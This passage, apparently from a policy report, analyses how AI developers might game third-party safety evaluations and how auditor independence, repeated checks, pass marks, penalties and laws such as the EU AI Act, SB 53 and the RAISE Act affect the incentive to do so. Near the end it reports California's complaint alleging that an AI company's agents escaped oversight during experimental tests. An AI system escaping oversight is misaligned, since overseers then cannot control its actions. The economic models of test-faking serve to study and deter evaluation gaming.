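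In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. This would help with lawsuits and lost income, but it would do less when a developer doesn't hire the evaluator again, because the developer can always say that it wanted different expertise this year.

### Who could pay and choose instead

A neutral body could keep developers from passing over evaluators who have written harsh reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide which auditor examines which developer. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, but the proposal calls for "neutral" assignment, while Gujarat used a lottery, which has the advantage that lobbying cannot influence who is chosen.

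Developers could choose whether to pay the fees, which is a significant weakness. Gujarat's factories had to have an audit, so a factory that disliked its new auditor couldn't opt out. A developer that expects a bad result from the clearinghouse could stay out, just as several security vendors left MITRE's evaluations. The clearinghouse would need a law that requires developers to take part, or large customers who insist on its reports.

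Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends the German TÜV organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model for setting up trusted third parties before a disaster. The TÜVs have long experience and a valuable reputation, but manufacturers today commonly choose and pay the TÜV company that tests their products, so copying the TÜVs wouldn't remove the conflict that Anderson described.

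Waiting periods would deal with the movement of staff between developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend them in both directions, and OpenAI's announcement lists "cool off periods" among its protocols. But they would keep out some of the people who best understand how a frontier developer trains its models, because those people have often worked for one. A rule that also covered work for a competitor would exclude most of them, since the leading developers all compete with one another.

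A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. Bak-Coleman mentions that two American heart associations let an expert with a conflict of interest discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could explain OpenAI's systems to an evaluation team but not help write its conclusions. Talks about a future job would need a stricter rule, because an evaluator can postpone them until the report is out.

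### Government testers

A government institute such as AISI doesn't need the developer's money, and its staff don't lose their jobs if a developer takes offence. But it usually needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so it depends on being invited, as other evaluators do, unless the law gives it a right of access.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU regulation would let official evaluators examine a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computers it runs on, and would give them every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. OpenAI and Anthropic currently decide how much to show their embedded evaluators, but this rule would give the European Commission a legal right to at least as much access as an employee gets.

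But governments have their own interests. They may want a domestic developer to succeed, or may plan to use its models themselves. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have also made US agencies less independent of whoever is in power, which is partly why it wants private auditors overseen by a federal body. One government could repeat another's tests, as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. The international network of testing institutes already has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

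### Grading the audit

Readers need to know how much an audit could have found, however the evaluator was chosen. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more non-public information and relies less on what the company says, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At level 4, the auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at level 3 or 4, for technical and organisational reasons.

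The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a six-week pilot as a full inspection. But Common Criteria has levels too, and they didn't stop vendors from looking for an easy lab. A lax auditor can claim to have done a level 2 audit as easily as a strict auditor can. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard terms of engagement, to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but Anderson's experience with Common Criteria suggests that the main difficulty will be getting it to use that power.

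## What makes gaming a bad bet for the developer?

Even an honest, well-funded evaluator will miss some gaming, so a developer can consider whether gaming is worth the risk. Economists usually model this choice as Gary Becker did in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of receiving it.

### The break-even chance of getting caught

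Suppose gaming earns a developer *G* if nobody notices and costs it *L* if somebody does, which happens with probability *p*. Gaming pays on average when

$$(1-p)G - pL > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, expects a better safety grade to bring in $100 million. If getting caught would cost it $1 million, gaming pays unless the chance of detection is above 99%, which no evaluator can promise. If getting caught would cost $900 million, gaming is a bad bet once the chance of detection is above 10%.

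This assumes that Larkspur loses the $100 million if it gets caught, perhaps because customers cancel their contracts. If it keeps the money, gaming pays whenever *G* is more than *pL*. The $1 million loss is then too small to deter gaming even if detection is certain, while the $900 million loss deters it if the chance of detection is above 11%. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) uses this second version. It also notes that people respond to the chance of detection they believe in, so an evaluator that keeps its checks too secret may deter few cheats even if it catches some.

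### Checking more than once

Repeated checks can make a mediocre inspection much more effective. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault, and three have a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.32)^3 \approx 69\%$$

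For a developer that stands to gain $100 million, the loss needed to deter gaming falls from about $213 million with one audit to $46 million with three. But the auditor has to choose the controls afresh for each audit, because if it always inspects the same eight, Larkspur can keep its faults in the other twelve.

*Data Governance* concludes that auditors should focus on noticing more faults and choosing better controls to inspect, partly because automated checks are cheap. But in its example, noticing every fault in the eight controls would raise the chance to only 40%, while inspecting 16 controls would raise it to 64%.

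Late detection weakens the deterrent, because a developer caught in the third year has already had two years of sales. A developer can also wait until testing is over to change its product. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a software update. HP had set the change to take effect several months after the update, so a retest soon after the update would have missed it.

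### What the simple model leaves out

Evaluators sometimes accuse honest developers of gaming, which is unfair and also weakens deterrence. Suppose a developer that games an evaluation gains $100 million if it goes undetected and loses $300 million if it is caught, and the chance of being caught is 30%. Gaming then loses $20 million on average. But if an honest developer has a 10% chance of being falsely accused and losing the same $300 million, honesty loses $30 million on average, and gaming becomes the better bet.

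False accusations are also a reason not to rely on rare checks and huge penalties, which would otherwise be the cheapest way to deter gaming. A huge penalty could ruin a developer that had only made an honest mistake.

Reputation is part of *L*, but it is hard to quantify. A safety scandal could drive away a developer's largest customers, or customers might forget it within months. AV-TEST certified a Qihoo 360 product again a few months after revoking the company's awards. The people who decide to game a test may also have left the company with their bonuses before anyone finds out.

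*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) surveys other complications, including repeat offenders and companies that report themselves. Lower penalties for a developer that admits a problem might help, because the developer usually knows about it first. But if the reduction is too large, gaming the evaluation and then confessing could become a good strategy.

### Why bigger penalties may not help

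The simple model treats *p* as fixed, but evaluators choose how often to check. Suppose a thorough check costs an evaluator $1 million, always detects gaming, and is worth $10 million to the evaluator when it does. The evaluator will check only if it thinks there is at least a 10% chance of finding gaming. If developers never gamed their tests, the evaluator would stop checking, and gaming would then be a good bet.

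In the equilibrium, developers game 10% of the time, and evaluators check just often enough to make gaming break even. If undetected gaming gains a developer $100 million and getting caught loses it $100 million, evaluators check half the time. If the loss rises to $900 million, they check only 10% of the time. The higher penalty saves money on inspections, but developers still game 10% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties".

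The paradox disappears if the evaluator commits to a rate of checking and keeps to it even when it rarely finds anything. The random repeat measurements in Gujarat worked something like this. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, reach a related conclusion about an employer testing a probationary worker who may fake good results. If the employer can commit in advance, it should keep the test the same throughout, even once it is nearly certain what the worker is like. By the same logic, a developer with a long clean record shouldn't get an easier test.

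### Effort moves to what the test measures

A developer can also get a misleadingly good score without doing anything that would justify a penalty, by putting its effort into whatever the test measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment. In its model, a worker has several tasks and limited attention, so paying more for one task draws effort away from the others.

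Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. This may make teachers work harder at teaching basic skills, but it may also make them neglect curiosity and clear writing, which standard exams don't measure. They show that a fixed wage can be better, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. More generally, the harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured ones should be.

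Suppose Larkspur's safety staff can either train its chatbot Finch to refuse harmful requests, which a benchmark measures, or monitor the company's internal agents, which nobody outside can see. If a large contract depends on the benchmark, Larkspur will move people from monitoring to refusal training. Finch will really become better at refusing, so this isn't gaming, but Larkspur as a whole may become less safe.

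A composite score doesn't solve this problem if it combines only things that are easy to measure. Larkspur would still neglect monitoring if its grade covered twelve kinds of harmful request instead of one. A ranking makes things worse, because there is usually another developer to overtake, which gives Larkspur a reason to move more staff off monitoring. A pass mark at least gives Larkspur no reason to move anyone else once Finch is safely above it.

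Weak rewards work only if the developer would do a decent amount of safety work anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two other remedies. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Larkspur could apply the second remedy by creating a separate monitoring team whose budget doesn't depend on Finch's grade.

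### Giving a gameable score less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight to put on a score when people will manipulate it more if it matters more. In the notation used earlier for Goodhart's law, the score is *s* = *q* + *t*, where *q* is real safety and *t* belongs to the particular test. Frankel and Kartik in effect assume that *t* grows with the weight β that buyers put on the score:

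$$s = q + \beta g$$

Here *g* is how readily a particular developer games, which varies from one to another. Buyers judge safety as β*s*. (They can also subtract the average amount of gaming, so only the differences matter.) If *q* and *g* both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the average squared error in the buyers' judgement is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the error from discounting real differences in safety, and the second is the error from mistaking gaming for safety. The total error is 1 whether buyers take the score at face value (a weight of 1) or ignore it (a weight of 0), so in this example full trust is no better than having no test.

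Buyers who notice the gaming will put less weight on the score, and developers will then game less. The two sides will settle at a weight of about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. But the best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Buyers do better if they trust the score a little less than the evidence seems to justify, because developers then game less and the score becomes more reliable.

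The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once developers have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, the scores are reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so each buyer will be tempted to use the higher weight. A small buyer has no reason to hold back, since its choice barely affects how much developers game. A regulator, or a government that buys a lot of AI, could commit to a lower weight.

The improvement in this example is modest, about 9% of the error. It can be much larger if the least safe developers are also the most eager to game. But if every developer gamed equally, all scores would rise by the same amount and buyers could subtract it.

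For a composite score, this suggests giving less weight to the parts that some developers can game much more easily than others. A ranking tends to do the opposite of what Frankel and Kartik recommend, because a tiny lead in the score can decide who comes first. Pass marks have the same problem near the threshold, so a buyer might do better to treat a pass as one piece of evidence among several. (This goes a little beyond the paper, which considers only rules where each extra point has the same effect.)

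Frankel and Kartik also assume that gaming produces nothing of value. If training for the test makes a system safer in general, the score deserves more weight.

### Setting the pass mark above the real standard

A tester can also expect some faking and design the test around it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) considers a tester who wants to approve only products that meet a standard, and a maker who can pay to fake a better result but must pay more for a bigger lie.

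Suppose a system is safe enough if its true score is at least 80 out of 100, approval is worth $100 million, and faking each extra point costs $10 million. With a pass mark of 80, a developer whose true score is between 70 and 80 can profitably fake a pass. If the evaluator raises the mark to 90, a developer at 79 would have to spend $110 million to reach it, which is more than approval is worth. A developer at 86 will spend $40 million and pass. Every safe system passes and every unsafe one fails, although many of the passing scores are fake.

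Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". It is hard on honest developers, since one that is truly at 86 and refuses to fake will fail. (In practice it might spend the $40 million on making its system safer, which the model doesn't allow for.)

The method works less well when faking is cheap. At $4 million per point, the evaluator would need a pass mark of 105, which doesn't exist. With a mark of 100, any developer whose true score is above 75 can profitably fake a pass. The best test then sometimes approves systems that the evaluator knows are unsafe. A developer with a true score of 78 would have to spend $88 million to fake a score of 100, leaving a profit of $12 million. If the evaluator gives systems that score 78 a 12% chance of approval, the developer does just as well by being honest, and the evaluator wrongly approves 12% of these systems instead of all of them.

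If faking is even easier, the best test must also reject some safe systems. A safety regulator would struggle to defend approving dangerous systems at random, so test designers should probably make faking harder, for example by using fresh prompts and checking that the tested system is the one on sale.

If a developer loses nothing by faking a result, the test is useless unless the evaluator can detect the faking. An evaluator that can see how much a developer has faked can mark the result down accordingly, but this requires more grades than pass and fail. As described earlier, developers learn less about a hidden test from broad grades, so the evaluator has to compromise between broad and fine grades.

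Raising the pass mark doesn't help with a ranking, because a ranking rewards whoever scores highest. With a composite score, a developer can make up for a weakness by faking whichever part is easiest to fake. Setting a separate pass mark for each part that matters would be safer.

### What a bad result costs today

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies and governments responded to outside evaluations. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of those findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

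Companies had made no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator, would count as not responding. The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%. Still, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has fixed a serious problem that an evaluator found.

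This has a mixed effect on gaming. If a bad result does a developer little harm, the developer gains little by avoiding one, so *G* is small and the temptation to game is weak. But OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that a bad result can already hurt a developer when the developer's own rules attach consequences to it.

Raising the cost of failing a test could increase gaming. Suppose failing costs a developer $100 million, and getting caught gaming the test costs another $300 million. A chance of detection above 25% is then enough to deter gaming. If a new law raises the cost of failure to $600 million and changes nothing else, the chance of detection has to be above about 67%. Lawmakers who attach serious consequences to a test also need to pay for better detection or increase the penalty for gaming.

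### Penalties for false or incomplete safety statements

No major AI law has a specific offence of gaming a safety test. The nearest rules concern what developers tell regulators and the public.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Relevant offences | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that it requested, or refusing it access for an evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
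| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the developer's own published safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Making false statements or failing to file required reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines in the earlier examples roughly match these maximums. A single fine under SB 53 can reach $1 million, which deters Larkspur only if detection is almost certain. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the largest EU fine would be $900 million, which in the earlier example deters gaming whenever the chance of detection is above 10%. A regulator might impose much less than the maximum.

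The EU offence of supplying misleading information applies to what developers tell the Commission, so it doesn't directly cover misleading claims in a system card. The AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to test them and reduce serious risks. Developers who sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply. Signatories also promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models, including its evaluation results. Developers can be fined for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone.

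The draft EU enforcement rules that Uuk discusses would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, so a developer could still be penalized long after release. They would also let the Commission act before a case is finished, for instance by keeping a model off the market. But the draft doesn't require the Commission to publish what its evaluations find. If customers never hear about a bad finding, the developer's reputation may suffer little.

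SB 53 covers public statements, but only those about catastrophic risk, which it defines by harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that inflated its score for refusing to help with ordinary fraud probably wouldn't break this rule. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects certain employees who report dangers, which could considerably raise the chance that gaming is detected, since staff can see internal records that outside evaluators can't.

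Selective reporting is harder to classify. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require a list of every test. If Larkspur describes two red-team exercises with good results and leaves out two with bad results, a court would have to decide whether the omission was materially misleading.

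New York's law will require large developers to register with the state and publish a safety framework. According to Bot Mutiny, all developers of frontier models will have to publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the public won't be able to get the incident reports through the state's public records law. When signing the law, New York's governor said the attorney general could sue over false statements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November. The fines in the table come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

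### Ordinary consumer law

A state can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

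California has yet to prove the complaint's allegations, which concern OpenAI's supervision of its agents, not a rigged score. But a false claim about a safety test could lead to a similar case. The unfair-competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court found 40,000 violations, the maximum would be $100 million, far above a single fine under SB 53.

### Proposals that aren't law

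US federal law has no equivalent of these state rules, and Congress has passed none of the bills its members have proposed to regulate frontier AI. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the federal government does have a framework for judging which frontier models developers may release. A freedom-of-information request produced 132 pages of records, but the framework was still mostly secret in September 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell what would happen to a developer that misled the evaluators.

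In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Audits could strengthen the weak deterrent of the current fines by raising the chance of detection. But a developer that stood to gain $100 million and risked only a $3 million fine could still expect to profit from gaming, even if auditors caught nine cheats out of ten. Audits would deter such a developer only if getting caught also lost it a lot of business.
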